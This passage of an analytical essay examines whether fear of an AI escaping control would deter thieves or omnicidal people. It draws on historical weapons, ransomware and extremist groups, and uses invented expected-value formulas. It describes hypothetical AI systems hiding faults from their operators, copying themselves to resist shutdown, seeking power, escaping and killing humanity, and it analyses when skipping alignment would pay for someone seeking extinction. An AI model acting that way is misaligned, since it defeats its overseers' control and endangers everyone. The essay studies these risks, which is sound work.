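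Ukraine, the United States and Britain blamed Russia. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over this and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) reports that three of the victims together lost nearly $1 billion.

The malware also hit Russia, where its victims included the oil company Rosneft. Russia cited these infections when it denied responsibility, and a Kremlin spokesman said the attack had done no serious damage in Russia. A few infections at home might even give an attacker an alibi, although there is no sign that the GRU planned them.

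It isn't clear whether the attackers foresaw how far NotPetya would spread. They chose where it started but did not confine it to Ukraine. Most of the loss fell on strangers, whom the attackers may not have cared about, and they may have considered the attack a success. EuRepoC lists it as the first in a series of disruptive operations, attributed to the same hacking group, that targeted Ukraine and badly affected third parties. This looks like reckless use, and the experience did not stop the attackers from carrying out more operations.

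WannaCry, which had appeared in May, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in Britain. Estimates of the damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Few North Korean computers connect to the internet, so the country had little to fear from its own malware. But WannaCry infected many computers in Russia and China, the two powers North Korea depends on most.

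WannaCry failed as a robbery, bringing in about $140,000, or less than a dollar for each infected computer. A British researcher stopped most of the spread within a day by accidentally triggering an off switch in the code. Some analysts suspected that it had got loose before its makers were ready. If they were right, nobody made a decision to release it that fear of losing control could have influenced.

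North Korean hackers have made far more from attacks on chosen targets than from WannaCry, including about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. They were already robbing banks before WannaCry, so its failure may not be what taught them to choose their targets. Still, the difference in earnings shows why a thief might avoid uncontrolled malware but keep stealing in other ways.

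Many ransomware gangs have guarded against one kind of blowback by directing their attacks abroad. Russian-speaking gangs such as DarkSide and REvil designed their ransomware to leave computers in Russia and most other former Soviet countries alone. The usual explanation is that Russian police rarely pursue hackers who rob only foreigners.

They did not always judge the danger correctly. In May 2021 one of DarkSide's partners attacked Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. DarkSide announced that it wanted only money and would check its partners' targets in future. It closed within days, blaming pressure from the United States. But a new gang called BlackMatter appeared that summer, and investigators soon linked it to DarkSide.

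Ransomware gangs could adapt like this because they can program their software to skip Russian computers and test whether it does. An AI system that had escaped would skip them only if it had its own reason to. A gang that couldn't align its system would therefore lose the precaution that has made ransomware safe enough to make a living from.

### How an escaped AI would be different

None of these weapons could plan or resist recall. The gas could not counter armies' improvements to their equipment, and WannaCry did nothing to stop the researcher from switching it off. But an AI system trying to keep itself running might hide its faults from the gang, or copy itself to other machines before anyone could stop it. Adaptation worked well for the armies that used gas and for the ransomware gangs, but with an AI it could fail or only appear to work.

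The people who used these weapons also survived their mistakes, so they could learn from them and try again. At Loos, British gas killed only seven British soldiers in the first three days, and even the losses at Zhejiang did not destroy the Japanese army. If each of Britain's 150 or so gas-cloud attacks had instead carried a 5% chance of killing everyone in the army, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.95¹⁵⁰, or about 1 in 2,200.

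Because of this difference, fear of losing control could deter people more from using an AI than from using any of these weapons. Armies and hackers kept using their weapons after losses they could bear, but we don't know whether they would have continued if losing control had been likely to kill them all. Contagious disease comes closest to that risk, and states held back from using it more than the other weapons. A gang that thought an escaped AI would be as bad as a pandemic might also hold back, but the states had other reasons for restraint, and most of them were less desperate for money than a gang might be.

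Everyone knows what an epidemic is, but nobody has seen an AI take over. A small group would have to judge the danger from the failures of weaker systems. So far these have been much more like the British gas attack at Loos in 1915, when some of the gas blew back on British troops but the army survived. If the group survived several such failures and fixed the cause each time, it could reasonably conclude that it was getting better at controlling AI. It might then switch on a more powerful system and be unable to regain control after a single escape.

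## Which people or groups have wanted to destroy humanity?

Some people have wanted nearly everyone to die, and a few have wanted everyone to die, including themselves, but none of them came close to achieving it. The armies that used gas and the hackers who released malware all wanted their own side to survive.

*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) gives the fullest account of people who have wanted to destroy humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman both study terrorism and unconventional weapons, and they began somewhat sceptical that terrorists could destroy humanity. They found that several violent groups had wanted to do so, but that the groups' ambition had "historically vastly outweighed their capability".

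Kallenborn and Ackerman define existential terrorism as action by a non-state group or individual that might cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. Besides people who want to kill everyone, this includes someone who wants to end civilisation but spare the population, and someone who causes a catastrophe by accident. Many definitions of terrorism require the attacker to be sending a message, but Kallenborn and Ackerman drop that requirement because a successful attack might leave nobody to receive it.

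They describe three ways terrorists could cause such a catastrophe:

- **Existential attack.** Terrorists use a weapon of their own, or trick others into using theirs, for example by provoking a nuclear war. This would take extraordinary skill. Kallenborn and Ackerman think biotechnology is the only existing technology that could plausibly let terrorists do it with their own weapon.
- **Existential spoiler.** Terrorists stop other people from preventing a catastrophe. A sympathiser inside NASA might sabotage a mission to deflect an asteroid. This could take only modest skill, but it works only if an asteroid is coming and nobody has time to launch another mission.
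- **Systemic harm.** An attack with a smaller aim leaves the world less able to deal with other dangers. If terrorists killed many people with an engineered disease, governments might restrict the research that scientists would need to stop a later pandemic.

Artificial superintelligence could play a part in all three. Terrorists might build a superintelligent system and ignore the advice on how to align it. They might remove the safeguards from somebody else's system, which Kallenborn and Ackerman suspect many terrorist organisations have the technical ability to do. Or a government might remove safeguards in a hurry to hunt down terrorists.

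In 2023 they put the immediate risk from superintelligence at zero, because nobody had built one. They expected the risk to jump once somebody did, and to keep growing as knowledge of the method spread. How far it grows depends partly on how much computing power the system needs, which Byrnes and his critics disagree about. Even if it needs a huge data centre, a radicalised employee with access to one might build it.

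### Apocalyptic religion

Some believers think a corrupt world must be destroyed before a better one can replace it. Most are content to wait for God or some other power to do it. Kallenborn and Ackerman worry about the minority who think they have to do it themselves.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had far more resources than any other group that has wanted to destroy humanity. It had a lot of money and thousands of followers, including some trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the sect had to start the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. After its candidates won no seats in Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, Aum turned to violence. It tried to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a machine for causing earthquakes.

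Most of Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work failed. The sect released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but it was a harmless strain used in vaccines, and nobody fell ill. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured thousands, and the police then arrested its leaders. The sect was rich, had its own laboratories and spent years trying to bring about the end of the world, but its deadliest attack killed fewer people than some lone gunmen have.

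Aum didn't want everyone to die. Torres notes that it expected people with "great karma" and those under the sect's protection to survive. Asahara would also have needed surviving followers to become a new Christ.

Other sects have turned their violence on themselves. In March 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American group that expected the Earth to be "recycled", killed themselves in the belief that they would board an alien spacecraft, but they attacked nobody else. Torres found no notable group that had wanted both to destroy the world and to die with it, but thought that one might appear. Apocalyptic movements tend to arise when societies are under extreme stress, and Torres expected climate change to cause a lot of it.

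### Hatred of humanity

A second motive is the belief that people are destroying the natural world and that it would be better off without them. In the early 1970s two college students in Chicago founded RISE, a group that planned to kill humanity with disease and repopulate the Earth with a small band of revolutionaries it considered enlightened.

RISE had a few recruits and could use other people's laboratories. Its founders soon narrowed their target from the whole world to the Chicago area, and officials doubted that even this smaller plan would have worked. The plot ended in January 1972, after some recruits went to the authorities. The police arrested the founders, who later fled to Cuba.

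Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a group wanting to repopulate the Earth needs it to remain habitable. This would have ruled out some ways of killing everyone, including an AI that stripped the planet for raw materials.

Others have called for eliminating humanity entirely. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto calls humanity an "alien species" and a "cancer" to be removed from the planet. In 1989 a contributor to the *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would kill only people. The Finnish writer Pentti Linkola said he would gladly press a button that killed him if millions of others died too, though that falls well short of extinction. There is no sign that any of these people tried to act on their statements.

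Some people want humanity to end but don't want to kill anyone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children and rejects violence and coercion. James Lee also wanted people to stop having children, but in 2010 he took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in Maryland to demand programmes about it, and the police shot him dead. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone on Earth.

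Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to destroy industrial society, not humanity. He was a gifted mathematician whose 17-year bombing campaign killed three people.

### The belief that life is suffering

Negative utilitarians care mainly or only about reducing suffering. The most extreme version of their view seems to imply that killing everyone painlessly would be right, because the dead do not suffer. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this as an objection to the theory in 1958, describing a "benevolent world-exploder" who wipes out humanity to end suffering. As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual who had explicitly adopted the idea.

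On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring four other people. The clinic was closed to patients that day, and its staff said the stored embryos were safe. The FBI called the bombing terrorism and said Bartkus had held nihilistic views. In a recording that appeared to be his, the speaker was angry that he had been brought into existence without his consent.

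Federal prosecutors later charged Daniel Park, of Washington state, with supplying Bartkus with material for the bomb. They alleged that both men believed that people should not have children and that death is better than life. Park died in custody that June, before he could be tried.

Investigators also said that Bartkus had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. It is unclear whether the program told him anything he couldn't have found elsewhere. There is no evidence that he asked an AI system to attack anyone.

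Bartkus was willing to die, and he seems to have thought that nobody should have been born. But he attacked one clinic, and we don't know whether he would have killed everyone if he could. Most people who think it is wrong to have children, including David Benatar, the philosopher best known for defending that view, do not conclude that anyone should kill people who already exist.

### Personal grievance and nihilism

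A person may also come to hate everybody without following any doctrine. Torres's example is Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 and then killed themselves. Their largest bombs, which failed to explode, could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Torres believes they would have pressed a doomsday button if they'd had one. This is a guess, but it has some support in Harris's journal, where he wrote that no one should survive.

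Torres also discusses Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who fell out with his town over zoning. In 2004 he armoured a bulldozer, spent two hours demolishing buildings, and then shot himself. He killed nobody else, and some residents thought he had tried not to. Torres asks what would happen if someone like Heemeyer had a grudge against civilisation instead of a town. But Heemeyer's grudge was against particular people he thought had wronged him, and that kind of anger need not extend to strangers.

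Torres suspects that this group has more potential members than any other. Kallenborn and Ackerman likewise think that, among 8 billion people, at least a handful would almost certainly decide to exterminate humanity because of depression, trauma, delusions or a private belief system.

### Who counts as a danger?

Torres's 2016 typology lists five kinds of agent that might deliberately cause a catastrophe on this scale: religious terrorists, ecoterrorists, people with private motives, rogue states and superintelligent AI. Rogue states are unlikely to want extinction. Torres regards AI as an agent with its own goals once it is intelligent enough. The typology would also include someone who deliberately programmed such a system to be hostile.

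People with the same motive can have different goals, so in 2023 Torres proposed sorting these people by goal too: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, or causing extinction. RISE wanted to kill almost everyone, and Kaczynski wanted to destroy civilisation. Aum, the best-organised of them, wanted to start a war, a goal that depended on some people surviving. Only the Gaia Liberation Front clearly wanted extinction.

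In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He thinks that if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, some people would use one out of ideological hatred, nihilism or revenge, because of a delusion, as part of an extortion plot, or just to see what happened.

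Many people in the apocalyptic residual would not want humanity to end. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if 15% of the world's population dies, and several hundred people who each wanted to destroy one city might together kill that many. An extortionist who blew up a city would belong to the residual but would not be omnicidal. An estimate of the residual's size therefore overstates how many people want everyone dead.

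### People who would welcome a successor

Some people who work on AI expect it to replace humanity and are fairly happy about it. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that succession from people to AI is inevitable and that we should prepare for it instead of resisting it. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard him argue for it at a party, summarises it in *Life 3.0* (2017) as the belief that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step in the cosmic evolution". Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress, has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, according to an early statement of its views.

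None of these people proposes to hurt anyone. Sutton thinks of AI systems as something like humanity's offspring, and parents can be glad their children will outlive them without wanting to die early.

The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that if we could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. But his argument starts from a duty to improve the future "at a comparatively low cost to ourselves", so it would not justify a massacre.

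In *The Artilect War* (2005), the computer scientist Hugo de Garis describes "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines even though the machines might exterminate humanity. He largely counts himself as one. He predicted that a war over whether to build the machines would kill billions of people, and the prospect horrified him. A Cosmist accepts a risk of extinction in order to build the machines, but doesn't want extinction. He might fear an AI's escape less than a thief would, but would have no reason to hope that it killed anyone.

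### Telling an AI to destroy humanity

In April 2023 an anonymous person gave an AI system called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity and posted the results online. The system used Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model set its own steps towards a goal and carry them out. Its other goals were to dominate the world, cause chaos, control people by manipulating them, and become immortal.

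ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and posted about it on Twitter. It also tried to recruit another AI model, which refused to help. Twitter suspended the account within weeks, after it had gained thousands of followers. ChaosGPT harmed nobody. The creator's motive is unknown, but publishing videos of it suggests a joke or a demonstration, since someone who seriously wanted to kill everyone would have had good reason to keep quiet.

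In *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (Stone, September 2023), Ackerman said that terrorists might create a malevolent AI and tell it to destroy humanity, but that this would be extremely difficult and was highly speculative. He said an AI able to do it might be five years away, or fifty, or might never exist, and that he was not very worried about existential terrorism.

ChaosGPT remains the best-known attempt of its kind, but its failure is weak evidence about what would happen if someone tried again today, because it failed mainly due to the model being able to do little more than search the web and write posts. An agent with ChaosGPT's goals and the skills of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could do real damage, though far less than would be needed to kill everyone. The user would also have to get around the model's training to refuse, or use a model without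 that training.

### How rare are they?

Nobody has measured how many people would destroy humanity if they could. One argument that very few would is based on what terrorists usually want. Brian Jenkins, who studied terrorism at the RAND Corporation, argued in the 1970s that terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. Most have political aims that need a surviving public. Max Abrahms, in *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008), argues that many people join terrorist groups mainly for the company of other members, which they would also lose if humanity were destroyed. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe existential motives as "by no means common among terrorists" in Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, a shorter version of their paper.

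People who kill strangers for no political reason are a more worrying group. *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, a post on a forum about AI risk, suggests that the sort of person who becomes a mass shooter might try to use general AI to hurt as many people as possible. The post gives even odds that such a person exists, that one of them gets the code, and that one who has the code manages to take over the world with it. Multiplying these gives a one in eight chance of a malicious takeover, assuming that AI improves very suddenly. This estimate is only as reliable as the three probabilities behind it, which are guesses.

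One reader replied that anyone who wanted to cause as much suffering as possible, and would sacrifice a lot to do it, already has much deadlier options than a shooting. We hardly ever see anyone use them, so such people must be very rare. Another reader pointed to a summary of research for the US Department of Justice, which found that mass shooters usually have a violent or traumatic past, a recent crisis, and easy access to guns. Few mass shooters seem to be trying to kill as many people as possible.

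The post's author admitted not knowing this research, but replied that one person among eight billion might be enough. The author also argued that history can't tell us how many people would destroy the world, because hardly anyone has ever had the chance. This is a fair point about extinction, but it doesn't fully answer the first reader. People have had many chances to kill more people than a typical mass shooter does, and few have taken them, either because few want to or because those who do are rarely capable of careful planning.

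Even a determined person might fail to obtain general AI. A commenter who claimed to be better placed than most people to get the first one estimated the odds of stealing it. The plan was to meet a famous technology executive (a 1% chance), become a trusted ally (0.5%), hope that this executive built general AI first (2%), and then betray him successfully (5%). Multiplied together, these give one chance in 20 million. The commenter thought that serious dedication might improve the odds to one in 10,000.

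### What wide access would change

These difficulties protect people less as a technology becomes easier to get. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual" of people who would destroy a city. He offers no data for this figure, and it may be far too high for people who want to kill everyone, so it serves here only as an example.

Suppose that one person in a million would destroy humanity if given the means. That is about 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose also that only one in a hundred of those who have the means would go through with it and succeed. If the people with access to the technology are a random sample of humanity, the results look like this:

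| People with access | Expected number who would want to use it this way | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1 | 1% |
| 100 million | 100 | 63% |

If the true rate were one in 100 million, only about 80 people in the world would want to do it, and the chance in the last row would fall to 1%. Having a hundred times fewer such people lowers the chance as much as giving the technology to a hundred times fewer people.

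The people with access would not be a random sample. Employers can screen laboratory staff, and people with good careers usually have reasons to like the world as it is. But someone set on destroying humanity could spend years getting qualified.

Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of dangerous people would help much. Suppose a new weapon might let one person kill anything from a million people to everyone. The number of attackers needed to ruin civilisation could then be anywhere from one to about 10,000, and he would treat each power of ten in that range as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two spans about 0.3 powers of ten and the whole range spans four, so the chance of that is about 7.5%. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the number of dangerous people would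 reduce this kind of risk by 5% or 10%. If one attacker is enough, preventing disaster requires reducing the number to zero.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković replies that membership of the residual can change, and that totalitarianism creates a significant share of its members. His main illustration comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, where an astrophysicist sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The real cases fit his theory less well. RISE, Aum, Kaczynski and Bartkus all came from democracies, although Aum ran its communes much like a small totalitarian state.

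Kallenborn and Ackerman are most reassured that destroying humanity is currently much harder for one person than for a group. Lone misanthropes may be inevitable, but a group needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies can persuade several capable people to help end the world. Each new member could also expose the plot, as RISE's recruits did. AI agents could remove some of this protection by doing the work of accomplices. The activist who used them to steal records from a political campaign platform worked alone, so had no recruits who could go to the police.

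## Does the deterrent fail against people who want human extinction?

A thief who expects to lose control of a general AI has to weigh the money against the risk of dying if it escapes. But one of the rare people who want everyone dead, themselves included, could get that outcome whether the AI obeys an order to kill everyone or escapes and does so without being told to.

Let p again be the person's own estimate of the chance of keeping control, and let G be the value they put on extinction. Let q be the chance that an escaped system would kill everyone. If an obedient system would certainly succeed, the expected value of switching it on is

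pG + (1 − p)qG.

With G = 10, p = 0.1 and q = 0.5 (also invented numbers), that comes to 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. A thief who would gain 10 from success and lose 100 in an escape gets 1 − 90 = −89 from the same system. Even with no chance of control, the person who wants extinction still gets 5.

The formula contains no loss, so consequences don't deter this person. Deterrence by denial can still work, because the attempt takes resources and may fail. If c is the value of those resources, the attempt is worthwhile to the person only if p + (1 − p)q > c/G. Suppose c is 2, so the right side is 0.2. When q, the chance that an escaped system kills everyone, is 0.5, the left side is 0.55 and the attempt is worthwhile. When q is 0.01, the left side is 0.109 and it isn't. Most of that 0.109 comes from p, the one in ten chance that the system obeys. So if escaped systems rarely kill everyone, a person who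 wants extinction needs control almost as much as a thief does.

Like p, q is the person's own estimate. Warnings that AI will kill everyone should frighten a thief, but they would encourage someone who hopes the warnings are right.

### Why an escaped system might kill everyone

The main reason to expect a high q is instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal. Kallenborn and Ackerman, drawing on Bostrom, give the example of a superintelligent system that could kill everyone even though it was built only to calculate the last digit of pi. Pi has no last digit, so the system would never finish. More computers would let it calculate faster, so it has a reason to take all it can get and then build more. It can't calculate if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to get rid of anyone who might. It could also use human bodies and farmland as raw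 material.

MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, takes this furthest. It argues that such a system would also improve itself, persuade its programmers that it was friendly, and show no hostility until it was almost certain to win. MIRI would count alignment as solved "if there are any survivors". On that view, q for a misaligned superintelligence is close to 1. When q is 1, the formula gives 10 whatever p is, so someone who wants extinction would gain nothing from being able to control the system.

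Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less certain, but they give a second reason for worry that doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. People can flourish only in quite specific conditions, so most changes a powerful system made for its own purposes would be bad for us. They compare building a misaligned AGI to learning that superintelligent aliens are coming, with unpredictable motives and the power to wipe us out. This is a good reason not to build one, but it is less encouraging to someone who wants extinction, because a system with unpredictable motives might not harm people.

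### Would it want that much power?

Power is useful to people too, yet hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that many people plausibly would try if they could do it securely.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI takeover needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, in which the system seeks so much power that humanity loses its own, rather than just finding power useful. Thorstad argues that none of the leading arguments establishes this version, and extends the criticism to mathematical theorems about power-seeking. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite one such theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. But we can infer little from this about the few reward functions that people will actually use.

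The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that extreme power may serve most goals no better than moderate power. The system calculating pi could rent a data centre and avoid a war with humanity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a system far superior to us could take over with little difficulty. They also expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, such as "maximize pleasure", which have no limit in time or space and so always leave more to gain. A system that can do many things at once also wouldn't have to choose between its work and seeking power, just as drinking water to stay alive doesn't keep people from looking after their health in other ways.

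These answers work better for a system that far surpasses people than for one just clever enough to escape. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar view by formalising the problem. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may not predict much, because we can't always say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know its goals. An army, for example, is more useful than a laboratory for guarding a border but less useful for curing a disease. He thinks the idea predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would include both the army and the laboratory. So q probably rises with the system's ability, and a group that could build only a modest system should expect less from its escape.

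### Could it win?

An escaped system that seeks power may be too weak to get it. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that such a system would face people equipped with the best available technology, including other AI systems. If a sect's system escaped into a world full of more capable AIs that their owners controlled, people might soon stop it.

Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no smarter than people could still defeat humanity if they outnumbered us, had more resources and worked together. But a single escaped system would first have to make many copies of itself or recruit other people's AIs.

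A misaligned AI might also try to take over too early. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a system that expects its developer to delete it may take a small chance of success over certain defeat, and another might overestimate its strength. A failed takeover could leave the person who wanted extinction without another chance. The post *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* suggests that enough harm from AI could slow or stop AI research, as moratoriums slowed research on nuclear and biological weapons.

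The system might instead hide. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* notes that once people have permanently lost control, an AI has billions of years to carry out its plans. If the system stayed hidden for 50 years, the thief might never suffer from it, and neither would most of the thief's victims. But that delay is no drawback to someone who wants human extinction and doesn't mind when it happens.

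### Would it kill the people it needs?

AI systems run on chips and electricity that people supply. AI Impacts argues in a blog post that an AI that killed everyone would destroy the system that sustains it. Much of the knowledge behind power grids and chip factories exists only in the heads of experienced engineers. The AI might be able to work it out alone, but it couldn't be confident of this without testing, and killing everyone before then would risk its own survival. This risk should restrain a careful system, but a careless one might kill everyone anyway and then fail, and the sect would still get the extinction it wanted.

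In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how long AI would need people. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within 10 years AI systems will be able to maintain themselves and keep growing in number without people. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

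Lee's doubts come mostly from watching robots. Six years ago he saw small delivery robots that worked well and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while robots need repairs. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the semiconductor factories if everyone in the industry disappeared, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on what those workers know because it is profitable, or that the AIs will learn well enough to rediscover it by trial and error. She also thinks a superintelligent system might skip humanoid robots and design tiny machines that copy themselves.

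Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI would have to keep alive if it could direct them through cameras and earpieces. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand would be enough, with millions of robots doing the rest of the work. Lee suggests tens of millions, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone there to do the 1% of the work that its robots can't.

Byrnes expects AI to need people only very briefly. In *Foom & Doom 1* he accepts that killing everyone while still depending on them would be a murder-suicide, and that an AI with long-term goals is more likely to want to survive. The AI could first gain power, let the world build chips and robots for a few decades, and only then kill everyone, but he believes it could do so after very little preparation and then rebuild what it needed. He finds this more plausible if the world already has enough chips to run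 hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, which he expects because he estimates that each one needs little computing. If each needed a thousand times as much as he estimates, as some of his critics think, the same chips would run only hundreds of thousands.

In one version of the idea, everyone dies, leaving a single AI as clever as von Neumann, running on a chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It keeps running when the power grid fails, and it scavenges parts to make more robots and copies of itself. This shows how an AI might recover from a very small start, but not that a cautious AI would choose to take that risk.

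Critch and Tsimerman describe a slower route to extinction, in which two AGIs win a world war with the help of human allies. The AGIs then keep the survivors comfortable and entertained while quietly building an economy that can run without people. Once it is ready, they use the survivors as building material and fuel. The scenario is fictional, but it shows that an AI's need for people might delay extinction without preventing it.

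Killing everyone is also hard, as Michael Vermeer of RAND argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. The survivors might not last long if an AI hunted them down, but an AI that only wanted people out of its way might not bother.

The person therefore has to estimate q by multiplying three probabilities. Suppose they think an escaped system would try to take over with probability 0.8, would win half the time, and after winning would kill everyone half the time. Then q is 0.2. If p is 0.1, trying is worth 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, which is more than a cost of 2. An obedient system might also be too weak to kill everyone. If it would succeed only half the time, the total falls to 2.3, which is still more than the cost. But if they put each of the three steps at 0.2, q is 0.008 and the attempt isn't worth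 the cost.

### What each kind of person could lose

The formula fits someone who hates humanity and doesn't care what comes afterwards. Critch and Tsimerman imagine people who want to punish the world for past genocides or oppression. If everyone died, these people would have the revenge they wanted, and they wouldn't care who or what had carried it out.

A person who wants to end suffering has more to worry about, because an escaped AI could cause a great deal of it by keeping tens of millions of people as workers for 50 years. So a committed negative utilitarian may fear some kinds of escape, even while hoping for one that kills everyone quickly.

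Someone who wants nature to flourish without people could lose even more. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a forum post, argues that an AI truly indifferent to sentient life would destroy all sentient life that came from Earth. Suppose this person values human extinction at 10 and the loss of all other life at −100. Let r be the chance that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy the rest of nature. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, trying is worth 5.5 − 45r, which is negative if r is above about one in eight. Fear of an escape should then stop them, unless they expect people to destroy all other life anyway. In that case, they would value doing nothing at −100, while trying would be worth −84.5 even if r = 1.

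A group that plans to survive has much the same reason as the thief to fear an AI's escape. For example, an AI that killed everyone would have defeated RISE's plan. But a sect that believes it has supernatural protection may expect to survive whatever the AI does. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that some apocalyptic believers accept that all physical life will end and trust that something immortal will remain. People with either belief would see little to fear in an escape. A group that needs the world to end in a particular way, such as through a war that starts on a certain date, has more reason to want control of the AI. However, believers can often reinterpret a prophecy to fit whatever happens.

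Critch and Tsimerman also imagine people who want to give AI a "fresh start" without humanity's flaws. These people would presumably want the AI to be a worthy successor, and would be disappointed if, as Byrnes expects, a misaligned superintelligence spent aeons pursuing desires that we would find "bizarre and pointless".

The last motive Critch and Tsimerman describe is a wish for power over others, which killing everyone would express most fully. Someone with this motive might not get what they wanted if the AI escaped their control, even if everyone died, because the AI would have the power instead.

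Would-be rulers need obedient subjects, so an escaped AI gives them nothing. Kallenborn and Ackerman worry about terrorist leaders or an "erratic tech billionaire" who might release a superintelligence in the belief that it shared their ideology. The risk of escape should deter such people as it deters a thief, but they may not recognize that risk. Someone who wants to make people suffer also needs control, because an escaped AI may kill its victims too quickly. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues that an AGI loyal to monstrous people could produce something worse than annihilation. The difficulty of alignment makes that outcome harder to bring about, even when it doesn't prevent extinction.

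### Is it cheaper to give up on alignment?

A thief has to build a system and then make it obey, but if q is high, someone who wants extinction only has to build it. Suppose that building the system costs 2, and that aligning it costs another 5 and raises the chance of control from 0.1 to 0.95. A thief who would die in an escape gets 9.5 − 5 − 7 = −2.5 from the aligned system, so they shouldn't build it. If q is 0.5, the person who wants extinction does better without alignment, getting 3.5 rather than 2.75. But if q is 0.01, they lose 0.91 without alignment and gain about 2.5 with it. They would then have to solve the same technical problem as the thief, but they wouldn't fear failure as the thief does.

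Skipping alignment probably saves less with language models than with the brain-like systems that Byrnes expects. Most of the cost of a language model goes into giving it abilities, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider alignment techniques essential for making AI behaviour "predictable and useful". Without them, the group may get a system that can't complete a long plan, whether its own or someone else's. To give a brain-like system particular goals, a thief would need a reward function that nobody yet knows how to write. A thief who didn't mind what goals the system had could use a much cruder one, though it might only produce a system that cheats to get its reward and does nothing else.

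Someone who welcomed an AI's escape would also save time, because they could skip the testing, isolation and monitoring that a thief has good reason to carry out.

If the sect used a ready-made model that its makers had aligned well, the model might refuse to help and also have no goal of killing anyone if it escaped, so q would be close to zero. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that an AGI with a robust goal of resisting misuse would usually manage to resist it. So a company that aligned its model well could protect people from a sect, which the difficulty of alignment can't do. But if the sect could retrain the model to obey it, p would be high and the sect wouldn't need the model to escape.

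### Finding people to build it

Even someone with nothing to lose needs a system capable of killing everyone. Groups that want human extinction have rarely had the skill for anything like that, and they struggle to recruit. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that people join ordinary terrorist groups out of family duty, for love or for excitement, but that few would accept the end of the world for such reasons. Any recruit might also go to the police, as some of RISE's did.

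A leader could falsely tell the engineers that the project was an ordinary robbery. But the engineers want to live, so they would fear the system escaping. They would want to align and test it before anyone switched it on, and might leave if the leader kept refusing to fund this work.

These obstacles may not last. Byrnes thinks that turning an unimpressive prototype into a superintelligence will take very little work, and MIRI expects weaker and weaker groups to become able to build AGI as chips and algorithms improve. Critch and Tsimerman add that a group might be able to practise an attack in simulated worlds until it has fixed every problem, which would make inexperience less of an obstacle. A group would then need fewer people who want everyone dead, though such people would be no easier to find.

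### How much difference hard alignment still makes

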